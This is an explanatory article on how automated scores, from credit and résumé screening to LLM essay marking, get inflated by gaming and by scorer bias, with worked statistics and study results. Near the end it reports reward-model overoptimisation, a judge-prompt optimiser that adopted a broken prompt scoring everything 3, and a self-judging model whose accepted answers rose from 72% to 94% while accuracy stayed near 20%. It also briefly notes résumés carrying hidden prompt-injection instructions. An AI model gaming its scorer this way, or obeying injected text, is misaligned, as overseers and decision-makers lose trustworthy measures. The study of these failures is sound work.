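# Inflated AI-computed scores: how automated assessments are gamed, and how evidence rules, audits and outcome data check them

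## What an automated score measures and what it means for it to be inflated

An automated score is a number that software assigns to a person, a document, an organisation or the output of another AI system to inform a decision. Banks use such scores to decide on loans, employers to choose whom to interview, and testing companies to grade essays. The practice is older than current AI. Analysts have estimated companies' default risk from accounting ratios since the late 1960s, and the automatic marking of short answers and essays also has a long research history. Large language models (LLMs), which take instructions in ordinary language and answer in text, have considerably widened its use because one general model can score almost any document.

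*Score inflation* is a rise in scores that exceeds any rise in the quality they should measure. Some of it comes from *gaming*, where people change what the scorer receives without changing the underlying quality. Some comes from the scoring system itself, which can start giving higher scores for the same quality even when nobody is trying to fool it.

### From inputs to a decision

Most automated scores are numbers that software produces by applying a rule or a model to inputs such as a CV, a set of accounts or an essay. The organisation then compares the score with a threshold, ranks people by it or uses it to set a price.

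Credit scoring shows the steps clearly. Gamba and Hennessy's *Manipulable Data, Goodhart's Law, and Credit Risk Prediction* describes a lender who sees one fact, x, about each borrower, such as the logarithm of a firm's asset value divided by its debt. The lender estimates two coefficients, a and b, from the repayment records of earlier borrowers, and a new borrower's credit score is a + bx. A fixed curve converts the score into a probability of repayment. The lender uses that probability to set an interest rate at which the expected return on the loan equals the risk-free rate. A model whose coefficients are estimated from past cases is a *fitted* model, and it works only as long as new borrowers resemble the old ones.

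Exam marking shows how much the middle step can vary. *Principles of AI use in marking* (Williamson, 2026), a working paper for England's exams regulator Ofqual, compares four types of system. The "classical" type computes features its designers chose and weights them to fit answers that people have marked. An expert can trace every mark, and the same answer always gets the same mark. A deep neural network trained on marked answers is just as repeatable, but even its designers cannot readily explain a given mark. The two newer types use an LLM, either fine-tuned (trained further) on marked answers or only prompted with instructions, and may give the same answer different marks on different occasions. An LLM that reads a piece of work and returns a score or a verdict is called an *LLM judge*. Ofqual's rules do not allow any of these systems to be the sole marker of a regulated qualification.

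A score, the quality it is meant to measure, and the later outcome are three different things. In essay scoring, most research systems grade pieces of about 300 words on the writing rather than the content, so the quality they are meant to measure is writing skill. The outcome might be how the student does in a degree course, which also depends on money, health and effort. *Predictive validity* is how well scores predict later observed outcomes.

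A system can agree with human markers without measuring the right quality. Williamson reports that research and industry guidance both treat such agreement as insufficient, and that with neural networks and LLMs, nobody knows before investigating whether the marks rest on relevant features at all. If longer essays tend to be better, a system that mostly tracked length could agree very well with examiners until students found out and wrote longer essays to raise their marks.

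### Goodhart's law and its variants

Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure fails once people act on it, got its name from monetary policy. In the early 1970s central banks began to steer by the money supply, and each picked the monetary aggregate that had shown the most stable relationship with national income, and hence with inflation. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, most severely for the aggregates that the banks had chosen as targets. The economist Charles Goodhart told a conference in Sydney that year that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" under pressure for control purposes. In *Goodhart's law* (2018), he calls the remark a humorous throwaway line that rested on limited observation. The best-known wording is from Strathern (1997), in *'Improving ratings'*, an anthropological paper on audit in British universities: "When a measure becomes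 a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Strathern was writing about examination performance, according to FORRT's *Goodhart's Law*, a glossary entry for researchers. In the same decade as Goodhart, the American psychologist Donald Campbell proposed a parallel law that the more a society bases decisions on a quantitative indicator, the more pressure there is to corrupt the indicator, and the more the indicator distorts the process it should monitor. Campbell went further than Goodhart by claiming that the work suffers as well as the number. One of his examples was police officers who, under pressure over the share of crimes they solved, put off recording a complaint until they had solved it.

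These are sayings more than theories, and they cover several different mechanisms. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, separate four:

- Regressional: whoever selects for a high score also selects for error in the score. The applicant at the top of a list of a thousand was probably good and also lucky.
- Extremal: at extreme scores, the relationship seen in ordinary cases no longer holds. A scorer fitted to 300-word essays, among which the longer ones were better, gives top marks to 3,000 words of padding.
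- Causal: the organisation's own intervention breaks the link. A teacher coaches a class in test technique, and results on two tests that used to move together no longer do so as closely.
- Adversarial: people with aims of their own act on the measure. Applicants copy phrases from the job advertisement into their CVs because the software counts matching words.

The four often occur together. Only the regressional effect is unavoidable, since any inexact measure has it, whether or not anyone misbehaves.

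### Score = quality + noise + gaming

A simple sum makes it possible to put numbers on this:

score = quality + noise + gaming

Noise is unintentional error, such as a lucky choice of exam question or an LLM judge giving a different answer on a second run. Gaming is the points a candidate gains without improving in quality. The first two terms are Manheim and Garrabrant's model of the regressional effect, and the third adds the adversarial effect. The sum leaves out extremal and causal effects, which change how quality affects the score.

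This section uses four statistical terms. The *variance* of a quantity is its average squared distance from its mean, and the *standard deviation* is the square root of the variance. The *covariance* of two quantities is the average product of their distances from their means. It is positive if they tend to rise together and negative if one tends to fall as the other rises. Their *correlation* is the covariance divided by the product of their standard deviations. It ranges from −1 to 1, and 0 means no linear relationship.

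Suppose a score is the sum of quality and noise, which are uncorrelated and each have variance 1. The score then has variance 2 and a covariance with quality of 1, so even without gaming it measures quality imperfectly, with a correlation of 1/√2, or about 0.71.

If gaming then adds a component with variance 1 that is unrelated to quality, the covariance of score and quality stays at 1, but the variance of the score rises to 3. The correlation drops to 1/√3, or 0.58.

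Now suppose weaker candidates game more, so that gaming has a covariance of −0.5 with quality. The covariance of score and quality falls to 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, and the variance of the score is 3 − 2 × 0.5 = 2. Their correlation is therefore 0.5/√2, or 0.35, half of what it was with no gaming.

Gaming can raise scores without making them worse at ranking people. If every candidate gains the same number of points, no variance or covariance changes and the correlation stays at 0.71. If stronger candidates game more, with a covariance of +0.5, the correlation rises to 0.75.

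The table also shows what an organisation would get from each kind of gaming. It assumes normal distributions (bell curves), an average quality of 0 and an average gain of one point wherever there is gaming. The 7.9% is the share of candidates who score above 2 when nobody games the score.

| | Correlation of score with quality | Average quality of the top 7.9% by rank | Share scoring above 2 | Average quality of those above 2 |
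|---|---|---|---|---|
| No gaming | 0.71 | 1.32 | 7.9% | 1.32 |
| Everyone gains one point | 0.71 | 1.32 | 24% | 0.92 |
| Gaming unrelated to quality | 0.58 | 1.08 | 28% | 0.69 |
| Weaker candidates game more | 0.35 | 0.66 | 24% | 0.46 |

### Uniform and uneven inflation

Inflation is *uniform* if everyone gains the same number of points and *uneven* if some gain more than others. An organisation that watches only its pass rate cannot tell which it has. In the table, the pass rate rises from 7.9% to 24% both when everyone gains one point and when mostly weaker candidates game the score, but the average quality of those who pass is 0.92 in the uniform case and 0.46 in the uneven one.

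Raising the threshold from 2 to 3 fully corrects uniform inflation, returning the pass rate to 7.9% and average quality to 1.32. If weaker candidates did most of the gaming, the same change also returns the pass rate to 7.9%, which could make the problem look fixed, but average quality recovers only to 0.66.

Inflation of the level and loss of ranking power are different faults, and a check for one can miss the other. To detect a rise in the level, an organisation has to compare current scores with a fixed standard, for instance by re-marking old and new work together. To detect a loss of ranking power, it needs independent evidence of individual candidates' quality to check whether the higher scorers really are better. Correlating scores with that evidence will not reveal a uniform rise. Grading on a curve, where a fixed share passes every year, cancels out a uniform rise but does not correct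 for uneven gaming.

Gamba and Hennessy make the same division in their credit model. If every borrower pads x by the same amount Δ, the lender only has to lower the score's intercept from a to a − bΔ to predict as well as it would with no manipulation. The lender can find this correction by re-estimating the score once on the padded data. Under some assumptions about the cost of manipulation, the lender does best by making the score steeper, so that all borrowers manipulate and pad by the same amount.

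In their model, though, weaker borrowers generally have more reason to manipulate, because the same rise in the predicted chance of repayment lowers the interest rate more when that chance is low. Suppose a default loses the whole loan and the risk-free rate is zero. Raising the predicted chance from 50% to 60% then cuts the interest rate from 100% to 67%, while raising it from 80% to 90% cuts it only from 25% to 11%. This theoretical result about loan prices may not apply to a pass mark, where people just below the mark probably have the most to gain and the weakest may not bother to manipulate.

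People also differ in how easily they can game a score. In *Muddled Information*, Frankel and Kartik (2019) model each person as having a natural action, which is what they would do if nobody were judging, and a gaming ability, which is how easily they can go beyond it. Their main result is that higher stakes make the observed action more informative about gaming ability and less informative about the natural action.

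Frankel and Kartik's slides for *Improving Information* illustrate the mechanism with a simple example. Going beyond the natural action by g points reduces a person's payoff by g²/γ, where γ is gaming ability. If the stakes are s and observers raise their estimate of a person by β for every extra point, an extra point adds sβ to the payoff and subtracts 2g/γ at the margin. The person stops where the two are equal, at g = sβγ/2. Inflation would be uniform if everyone had the same γ, but differences in γ make it uneven. For a given β, doubling the stakes doubles everyone's gaming and so quadruples its variance, the quantity that lowered the correlation from 0.71 to 0.58. Observers can partly protect themselves by trusting the score less, which means lowering β.

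In *Paying for Quality vs. Paying for Rank*, Gans and Kominers find that making a metric partly harder to game can increase gaming where scores set prices, such as wages or credit terms. This happens if gameable differences dominate the metric, because the market's trust in it then grows faster than the room for gaming shrinks. Where scores are used to allocate a fixed number of places by rank, they find that the improvement never backfires.

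All the numbers in the table assume normal distributions (bell curves), under which huge gains from gaming are very rare. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) examine how much this assumption matters in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*. They treat a score as the goal plus a discrepancy (noise and gaming together), allow the two to be related, and study what happens as an organisation raises its cut-off for selection. With normal distributions, and a goal that varies more than the discrepancy, the average quality of those selected keeps rising, but the correlation between score and quality among them shrinks towards zero. They call this "benign". The organisation can still use the score to find good candidates, but can hardly use it to rank them against each other.

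In their other case, the discrepancy is heavy-tailed, meaning that very large values are far more common than under a bell curve, and the largest discrepancies tend to occur where quality is lowest. Stricter selection then pushes average quality towards its minimum, because a very high score is much more likely to come from a large discrepancy than from high quality. This is one constructed example, and Majka and El-Mhamdi call for empirical work on how often heavy tails occur in practice. Still, it suggests particular caution when someone keeps only the highest scorer out of many, as in best-of-N selection among AI outputs.

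The correlation between scores and later outcomes also depends on how strongly quality affects the outcome. Suppose quality correlates at 0.5 with the outcome, because luck and circumstance also matter, and that the noise and gaming in the score have no effect of their own on the outcome. An ungamed score then correlates at 0.71 × 0.5 = 0.35 with the outcome. The heavily gamed score in the table would also reach 0.35 if quality determined the outcome completely. A correlation of 0.35 alone is therefore not enough to tell whether candidates gamed the score or the outcome was hard to predict.

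## How people raise their scores without improving

A person who scores just below a threshold can pass by improving at what the score is meant to measure, or by changing what the scorer receives. Their choice depends mostly on how much effort and money each option takes and how much they would gain from passing.

### A candidate who is 15 points short

Suppose an employer interviews everyone whose CV scores 70 or more, and one candidate's CV scores 55. The candidate could add 15 points by taking a 200-hour course that teaches the missing skills, or by spending an hour rewording the CV around phrases from the job advertisement.

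If an interview gives a candidate a 5% chance of a job worth $10,000 more than the alternatives, it is worth $500 to them. The course costs more than that, but rewording would leave a gain of $480. If the interview were worth $10,000, the course would leave a gain of $6,000 and rewording would leave $9,980. A bigger prize gives people more reason to pass, but rewording is still the cheaper way to do it.

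Both options lead to the same interview, so the course is the better choice only if its skills would add more than $3,980 to the candidate's later earnings, which is the difference between the $4,000 cost of the course and the $20 cost of rewording. Anything that makes rewording less attractive also favors the course, such as the candidate's own dislike of exaggerating or an audit that might expose it.

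There is probably also a limit to how much rewording can raise a score. If that limit is 10 points, this candidate needs another five from real learning. Gaining those five points through the course takes 67 hours and costs $1,333, which brings the total to $1,353. A candidate who values the interview at $500 now gives up, while one who values it at $2,000 does the coursework. Candidates who start at 60 or above can still pass by rewording alone.

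### Strategic classification

In *Strategic Classification* (2015), Hardt and colleagues describe this situation as a game between a Jury, which sets the rule for passing, and a Contestant, who wants to pass. The Jury moves first and publishes its rule. The Contestant has features x, such as the contents of a CV, and looks for the altered features x′ that give the largest value of:

(value of passing, if the rule accepts x′) − (cost of moving from x to x′)

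The Jury succeeds when its decision about x′ matches the correct decision about x. The Jury has to judge a rule by how well the rule will work after people respond to it, which it cannot learn from past data alone. Game theorists call this a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits to a move and the other then responds.

If everyone can pay $20 to add up to 15 points to their CV's score, the employer can correct for the inflation by raising the threshold from 70 to 85. This selects the right people to interview only if everyone whose unaltered CV would score between 70 and 85 pays for the extra points. A candidate who scores 80 with an unaltered CV is now rejected.

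This remedy also requires the employer to know how much effort or money gaming takes. Hardt and colleagues show that, for a natural class of cost functions, the Jury can get arbitrarily close to its best possible result, even if it must learn from a few labelled examples what a good candidate looks like. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) reports that the general problem of finding the best rule is computationally intractable.

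In the game, every change counts as gaming because the correct decision depends on the original features. In practice, some features cause quality. Knowing SQL, a language for querying databases, makes someone a better backend engineer, so a candidate who learns it deserves a higher score. Other features only accompany quality, as neat formatting may do if careful people tend to write neat CVs. One test is whether the person would do the job better if only this feature changed. A model trained on past cases cannot make the distinction by itself, because both kinds of feature correlate with quality in its data. A CV scorer also has no direct evidence of the skill, since it reads only the word "SQL", which anyone can type.

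AI has weakened the link between polished language and sound reasoning that automated essay scoring relied on. Hao (2026), in *AI-assisted Writing*, reports a comparison of AI-generated and human-written essays for the analytical writing test of the GRE, a US graduate admissions exam. The testing company ETS built its scoring engine, e-rater, on human essays, in which correct grammar and clear organisation usually came with sound reasoning. AI-generated essays did better than human ones on the language features even when their arguments were thin, and e-rater scored them higher than trained human raters did. Hao, a research director at ETS, wants future systems to give more weight to reasoning and use of evidence. He considers the problem most relevant to unsupervised writing, where a testing company cannot easily control the use of AI.

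### A field experiment on phone habits in Kenya

Dropping every feature that people can manipulate would often leave an organisation with little to score. In *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025) tried to measure how easily people can manipulate each feature and to weight it accordingly. They worked in Kenya, where 27% of adults had an outstanding "digital credit" loan at the time. Digital credit lenders score applicants on how they use their phones, and people game these scores. In one case from 2015, a fraudster spent months testing a lender's approvals with 30 SIM cards, then took $30,000 in a day and vanished.

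The researchers built an app that recorded more than 1,000 indicators of phone use, and 1,557 people in and around Nairobi installed it. Regulations prevented the team from making real loans, so the app paid people based on how it classified them. In some weeks participants earned a fixed amount whatever they did, so the team could see their normal behaviour. In other weeks they earned money for one behaviour, such as 12 Kenyan shillings (about 12 US cents) for every incoming call. The team randomly varied the behaviours and amounts to learn how easily people could change each habit.

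In the last stage, participants could earn up to 1,000 shillings if the app guessed that they were, for example, high-income earners. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to a standard or a manipulation-robust payment rule, and randomly chose who could see the formula. The online appendix that Björkegren and colleagues published in August 2026 gives an example of a disclosed formula: 200 shillings, minus 1 for every 10 texts sent, minus 1 for every 10 texts sent or received in the evening, plus 5 for every 10 calls made. Texting less or calling more doesn't raise a person's income, so anyone who does so in response to the formula is gaming it.

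The robust rule assumes that the cost of gaming rises with the square of the change in behavior, as in Frankel and Kartik's example. Changing a habit by m actions a week costs ½cm², where c is higher for habits that are harder to change, so a person who earns β per action stops at m = β/c. The standard income rule deducted 0.395 cents for each text sent, and the estimated c for texts was 0.035, so the model predicts about 11 fewer texts a week. The rule added 0.625 cents for each call made, but c for calls was 0.480, so the predicted increase is only 1.3 calls. The robust rule cut the weight on texts sent to 0.107 but lowered the weight on calls only to 0.542. It also dropped incoming texts and used evening texts, which are harder to manipulate.

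Some people can inflate their scores more than others because they find it easier to change their habits. Someone at the 90th percentile of ability to game the score found it twice as easy as someone at the 10th, and people who described their technical skills as advanced found it 9% easier on average.

The table shows the prediction error across all the characteristics the team tested. The error is the square root of the average squared gap, in dollars, between what people received under a rule and what they should have received given their true characteristics.

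| | Standard rule | Robust rule |
|---|---|---|
| No incentive to game | 3.66 | 3.74 |
| Incentive, formula secret | 3.78 | 3.71 |
| Incentive, formula disclosed | 4.64 | 4.13 |

With no gaming, the robust rule performed slightly worse than the standard rule because it put less weight on some informative habits. Disclosing the formula raised the standard rule's error by 23%, whereas the disclosed robust rule's error was only 9.3% higher than the secret standard rule's.

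Secrecy worked fairly well here, largely because participants guessed badly. When they knew only what kind of person the app was meant to identify, such as high earners, 38.5% of the estimated changes in their behaviour were in the direction that raised their payment, compared with 75.4% when they could see the formula. But the experiment was designed to limit what participants could learn from one week to the next, whereas the fraudster with 30 SIM cards had months to experiment.

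Some features of the experiment limit how far its results generalize. Phone use explained only about 3% of the variation in income, so the rules were weak predictors even without gaming. For the income challenge alone, the robust rule's advantage when the rules were disclosed was $0.19, about the size of the standard errors. According to the appendix, the team favoured characteristics for which the two rules differed enough to compare. These tend to be the most sensitive to manipulation, so the robust rule's average benefit could be smaller elsewhere.

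Many organisations respond to gaming by re-estimating their rule on newer data. In Gamba and Hennessy's credit model, one re-estimation is enough if every borrower pads by the same amount. Björkegren and colleagues simulate a harsher case with three behaviours, in which a random half of people can manipulate ten times as easily as the rest. The standard rule has a squared error of 0.25 on its training data and about 4,200 in use. Retraining on the gamed data moves the weight to another behaviour, people respond, and the next round nearly restores the original rule. After 1,000 rounds the rule still swings back and forth, with errors above 1,000 in use. The robust rule has an error of 6.9. Björkegren and colleagues chose these settings to show how badly retraining can go, and with other settings it settles down.

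### Rewording and adding to a résumé

Changing phone habits takes a week of effort, whereas an applicant can edit a résumé in minutes. Some edits are harmless, and some make the score more accurate because the original résumé understated a good candidate's abilities. Editing becomes a problem when the wording alone raises the score.

In *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, Chen and Xiao (2026) tested whether presentation affects LLM screening when competence is held fixed. They made up 102 candidates for 17 occupations, with two strong, two borderline and two weak candidates for each. Each candidate's résumé came in five versions: the original bullet points, a wordier text, continuous prose, an AI-polished text, and one with the layout errors that file conversion can cause. They used an automatic check to remove versions that lost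 a required fact or gained a skill.

Six small open models, with about 2 to 8 billion parameters, scored each résumé separately, and Chen and Xiao compared the scores of pairs of candidates for the same occupation. Rewriting the résumés changed the result of 28.5% to 45.6% of these comparisons, depending on the model. When one candidate was stronger, Llama-3.1-8B identified that candidate more often than the other models did, 78.1% of the time on average, but rewriting still changed 29.6% of its decisions. For Qwen2.5-7B, layout errors changed 47% of decisions, AI polish 40% and extra words 25%.

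These figures measure instability, and a changed decision can correct an earlier mistake. Under Chen and Xiao's definition, a tie that becomes a narrow preference also counts as a change. Chen and Xiao do not report that any style raises scores on average, so an applicant would not know in advance which version to send. An applicant with access to the same model could score several versions and send the highest-scoring one, though Chen and Xiao did not test this. Larger models may be more consistent than the ones in their sample.

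Adding qualifications has a more predictable effect. In *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) took 14 job descriptions from the Indian labour market and generated a résumé for each that met only the required qualifications. They then removed one to three required qualifications or added one to three preferred ones, which gave 15 versions per job, or 210 résumés. Four open-weight LLMs scored every résumé 20 times.

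For a backend engineer, the model MiniMax-M3 gave the original résumé an average of 72.0 out of 100. Adding three preferred qualifications raised the average to 81.2, and removing three required ones lowered it to 59.5. Each addition was a few words, such as a mention of Docker, a tool for packaging software, or Redis, a data store that speeds up repeated requests. Roy and colleagues designed the experiment to check that scorers respond to such qualifications, as they should. But the models scored only the text, so an applicant who had never used Docker could add the same words and expect the same 9.2 points, more than half of the 15-point gap in the earlier example.

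Whether those points change a decision depends on how the employer uses the score. When Roy and colleagues asked MiniMax-M3 for "shortlist" or "reject" instead of a score, it shortlisted every version of this résumé every time, including the one without the three required qualifications. An employer using the scores with a cut-off of 75 would have rejected the original and accepted the embellished version. The same score can also mean different things in different models. The score that best separated a model's own shortlisted résumés from its rejected ones was 53 for MiniMax-M3 and 73 for two of the other models.

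Asking a model to check each qualification separately did not fully solve the problem. All four models reliably detected added qualifications, but their detection rates for missing ones ranged from 26% for MiniMax-M3 to 87% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. A model at the lower end of that range gives an applicant credit for an extra claim but often doesn't penalize a missing qualification.

Some applicants hide instructions to the screening software in their résumés. Baxi, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models*, find that the advantage from these instructions is greatest when few applicants use them and fades as more do.

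Applicants also change how they describe themselves when they expect software to assess them. *How AI Assessment Tools Affect Job Candidates' Behavior* (Goergen, De Bellis and Klesse, 2026) found in research with more than 13,000 participants that people who believed an algorithm was judging them stressed their analytical strengths and played down empathy and creativity. This does not necessarily raise their scores, because they may be guessing wrongly about what the software rewards, like the Kenyan participants who could not see the formula. It does make applicants look more alike, so it is harder for employers to tell them apart.

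### Where gaming has gained little

Some scorers resist the obvious tricks. In *Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?*, Walsh and Ivan (2026) tested a system that scores short written answers about workplace and study situations from 1 to 5. An LLM checks each answer for specific behaviours, such as suggesting a way to settle a disagreement, and a regression model fitted to human ratings turns these into a score. Walsh and Ivan altered 545 answers by 318 students and scored them again.

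The unaltered answers averaged 3.11. Adding a sentence that named the skill under test changed the average only to 3.09. Adding one that retold the scenario made answers 77% longer but changed the average only to 3.12. Pasting in a second copy of the answer lowered the average to 2.82, a drop of 0.24 standard deviations, which is small by convention. Walsh and Ivan contrast this with an earlier study of an older type of neural scorer, in which duplicating the answer raised scores by 0.93 points on a scale from 1 to 6.

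One alteration, a stock sentence promising a "respectful, non-confrontational, and non-judgmental" approach, did raise the average, to 3.28 (d = 0.16). It also reduced the standard deviation from 1.17 to 1.02, more than any other addition did. The spread would narrow if weak answers gained the most, as expected when the best answers are already near the top of the scale. Walsh and Ivan tried only one such sentence, and several together might raise scores further.

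Answers to the wrong question scored poorly, averaging 1.69 when the two questions tested different skills and 2.38 when both tested the same skill, so a memorised answer would usually lower a student's score. The results probably depend heavily on the design, in which the LLM looks for particular behaviours instead of giving an overall impression. They come from one system, and both authors work for the company that runs the test.

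Data from real job applicants also show little sign of widespread inflation so far. In *Testing After ChatGPT*, Dabdoub and Pool used large archives of applicants' results on two cognitive tests and one personality test to check whether average scores changed after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The changes were statistically significant, as even tiny differences can be in very large samples, but they were close to zero and did not all go in the same direction. Dabdoub and Pool conclude that the data give no meaningful support to the idea of widespread cheating with LLMs.

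Robie, Wingate and colleagues (2026), in *Candidate generative AI use in pre-hire employment assessments*, likewise found no systematic relation between candidates' use of generative AI and their job-fit scores. Warning candidates against using AI reduced their self-reported use, but some may only have become less willing to admit it.

A stable average is good evidence against a general rise in scores but weaker evidence about who passes, because a small group of cheats can take many of the top places while hardly moving the average. Suppose 5% of applicants cheat and each gains one standard deviation, and that without cheating their scores would follow the same bell curve as everyone else's. The average rises by only 0.05 standard deviations. If the employer accepts applicants who score at least 1.5 standard deviations above the old average, 31% of the cheats pass, compared with 6.7% of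 the others, and about one in five of those who pass has cheated. The overall pass rate rises only from 6.7% to 7.9%, which a slightly stronger group of applicants could also produce.

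## How scoring systems inflate the scores they give

Scoring software makes mistakes even when nobody is gaming it, and some of those mistakes consistently favour one kind of work over another. Keeping only the highest scorers inflates the scores further. Training an AI system on these scores makes the problem worse, because the training rewards the scorer's mistakes.

### AI marks for 761 essays

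OpRaise's *AI in University Assessment* reports a Cambridge-led study from 2026 that compared AI marks with lecturers' marks. Students at three UK universities volunteered 761 psychology essays they had already submitted for formal assessment, and three LLMs (Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6) marked each one out of 100. The AI marks fell in the same degree class as the lecturer's for 35% to 65% of essays.

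The table gives results for a weighted average of the three models' marks. The rank correlation measures how closely the AI's ranking of the essays matches the lecturers'.

| University | Essays | Same degree class | Average gap in marks | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge | 133 | 63% | 5.2 | 0.65 |
| Nottingham | 172 | 53% | 5.2 | 0.50 |
| Manchester Metropolitan | 456 | 35% | 8.3 | 0.36 |

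Lecturers also disagree with each other. At Cambridge, the AI agreed with lecturers about as well as the team would expect two lecturers to agree, but it did worse at the other two universities. A university that wrote a single prompt would probably see less agreement, because the team tried 27 versions of the prompt on a fifth of the essays and used the best one for each model.

The models gave weak essays higher marks than lecturers did, and strong essays lower marks. On average, an essay that a lecturer marked at 50 got several more marks from the AI, and one marked at 75 got several fewer. Part of this pattern would appear with any second marker, because lecturers' marks contain noise. An essay given 75 was on average a little lucky, and another lecturer would tend to give it less. But another lecturer's marks would be about as spread out as the first one's. The spread of the AI marks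 was only 47% to 82% of the lecturers', depending on the model and university, which shows that the models do avoid high and low marks.

Suppose lecturers' marks follow a bell curve with a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 10, and the AI's marks have the same mean but half the spread. In the UK, a First usually needs 70 marks and a pass needs 40. The lecturers would then give Firsts to 16% of essays and fail 2.3%, while the AI would give Firsts to 2.3% and fail almost none. The AI would inflate results at the pass mark and deflate them at the top, but comparing average marks would not reveal either problem.

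In another study, researchers had two versions of ChatGPT mark 50 bioscience essays under four sets of instructions, according to Times Higher Education's *AI tends to mark students’ essays higher than humans* (2026). The AI averages were higher than the human ones in all but one case, and the largest gap between an essay's AI and human marks was 40 out of 100. As in the earlier study, the AI also marked weak essays higher and strong essays lower than humans did.

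The OpRaise team also found that the models gave higher marks to longer essays and to those with a wider vocabulary, more complex sentences and more connecting words. These features had almost no relationship with the lecturers' marks. Their effects on the AI marks were mostly small, and vocabulary had the strongest effect. Nobody altered the essays, so the study cannot show how many marks a student would gain by padding one. The scorer that Walsh and Ivan tested, which checks for specific behaviours in short answers, gave almost no extra marks for length, so this weakness probably depends on the scorer's design.

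LLM judges can be lenient towards code for similar reasons. In the field report *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, Wahi (2026), an engineer who ran such judges in production, describes some that gave too much weight to clean structure and descriptive comments and too little to faults that only matter when the program runs.

Correcting a lenient judge is difficult. In one of Wahi's early prototypes, a judge rated collections of code from 1 to 5. It gave a mix of 4s and 5s, missing the reference ratings by an average of 0.96 points. A second LLM repeatedly rewrote the judge's instructions, and the software kept whichever version came closest to the reference ratings. One rewrite replaced the whole marking scheme with placeholder text. The judge then returned nothing the software could read, so the software filled in a 3 for everything. The average error fell to 0.92, and the software adopted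 the broken version. Giving everything a middling score can lower the average error, even though the scores no longer separate good work from bad.

Marking the same work again would not have exposed most of these errors. When the OpRaise team had the models re-mark 100 essays over five days, Gemini gave the same mark 99% of the time, Claude 98% and GPT 84%. The three models also agreed with one another more closely than with the lecturers. Such agreement comes partly from the models making the same mistakes, though universities might take it for accuracy.

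### Why the best of sixteen is overrated

Developers often use best-of-N selection, which keeps the highest-scoring of N AI outputs. An employer who fills one vacancy from a ranked list of applicants does much the same. The winner's score is too high on average, even if the scoring system's errors aren't biased towards any candidate or output, because the highest score is likely to be one that an error raised. This is the regressional effect.

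In the first section's example without gaming, quality and noise each have a standard deviation of 1, and the score's is √2, or 1.41. The highest of 16 draws from a bell curve is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so the winning score averages 1.77 × 1.41 = 2.5. Quality and noise contribute equally to the variation in scores, so on average the winner is 1.25 better than the average candidate, and the other 1.25 is luck.

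More generally, the share of the winner's lead that reflects quality is

variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of noise)

If the noise's standard deviation is twice that of quality, its variance is four times as large, and only a fifth of the lead is real. The table shows both cases, in standard deviations of quality above the average candidate.

| Candidates | Winning score, equal spread | True quality | Winning score, noise twice as spread out | True quality |
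|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.46 | 0.73 | 2.30 | 0.46 |
| 16 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 3.95 | 0.79 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 5.61 | 1.12 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 7.25 | 1.45 |

Selection still helps here, since every increase in N finds a better candidate, but it is misleading for an organisation to report the winning score as the winner's quality. A worse scorer also produces higher winning scores. With 16 candidates, the noisier scorer gives the winner a lead of 3.95, while the winner's actual lead in quality is 0.79. With a perfect scorer, both figures would be 1.77.

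If the organisation scored the winner again, and the noise in the second score was unrelated to the noise in the first, the new score would average 1.25 in the equal-spread case. But an LLM judge that gives the same mark 98% of the time would mostly repeat its error too, so the second score has to come from a source with different errors, such as a held-out test.

All of this assumes that the scorer can rank the candidates better than chance. Candidates from one AI system are often close in quality, and a judge that does well on a varied collection can fail to separate them. *LLM-as-a-Judge Scores Are Unreliable Optimization Signals in Closed-Loop Table Recognition* (Kim, 2026) reports that between 37.5% and 49.1% of pairs of different outputs tied.

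### When more selection makes things worse

In the bell-curve example, true quality keeps rising as N grows. Gao, Schulman and Hilton showed in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) that it can also rise and then fall. They used a large *reward model*, a model trained to predict how much people will like an answer, to stand in for true quality, and trained smaller ones to imitate it. They then optimised a language model's answers for the smaller models' scores and tracked the large model's score.

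Their curves use a distance, d, for how far optimisation has moved the system from its original behaviour. It is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how different two probability distributions are, here between the answers the system gives now and those it gave at the start. For best-of-N selection the divergence is approximately

ln N − (N − 1)/N

where ln is the natural logarithm. Choosing from 16 candidates gives a divergence of 1.84 and a distance of 1.35, and choosing from 1,000 gives a distance of 2.43.

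Gao and colleagues fitted one curve to best-of-N selection and another to *reinforcement learning*, in which training makes high-scoring answers more likely:

best-of-N selection: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

R is the gain in true quality since optimisation began. The values of α and β are estimated from the data separately for each method and reward model. Roughly, α reflects how much useful information the score carries, and β reflects how fast the score's errors reduce the gain as optimisation continues.

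The best-of-N curve peaks at d = α/(2β). If α = 1 and β = 0.4 (values made up for illustration), true quality peaks at a distance of 1.25, with a gain of 0.63. This distance corresponds to choosing from about 12 candidates. Choosing from 1,000 yields a gain of only 0.07, even though the winning score is higher than with 12. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), where e is about 2.72. In the experiments, larger reward models and more training data generally gave better results before the decline.

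Newer training methods have not removed the problem. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) cites Rafailov and colleagues (2024) for over-optimisation in methods that learn directly from people's preferences, without a separate reward model. Combining several reward models reduced over-optimisation but did not eliminate it. Many developers now use a general-purpose LLM judge instead of a purpose-built reward model, and Zhou's own experiments test that setup.

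### Training against an LLM judge

Zhou had a model answer school maths problems, judge its own answers without an answer key, and train to give more answers like those it had accepted. Over two rounds, the share of answers the model accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct, checked separately and not used in training, stayed at about 20%.

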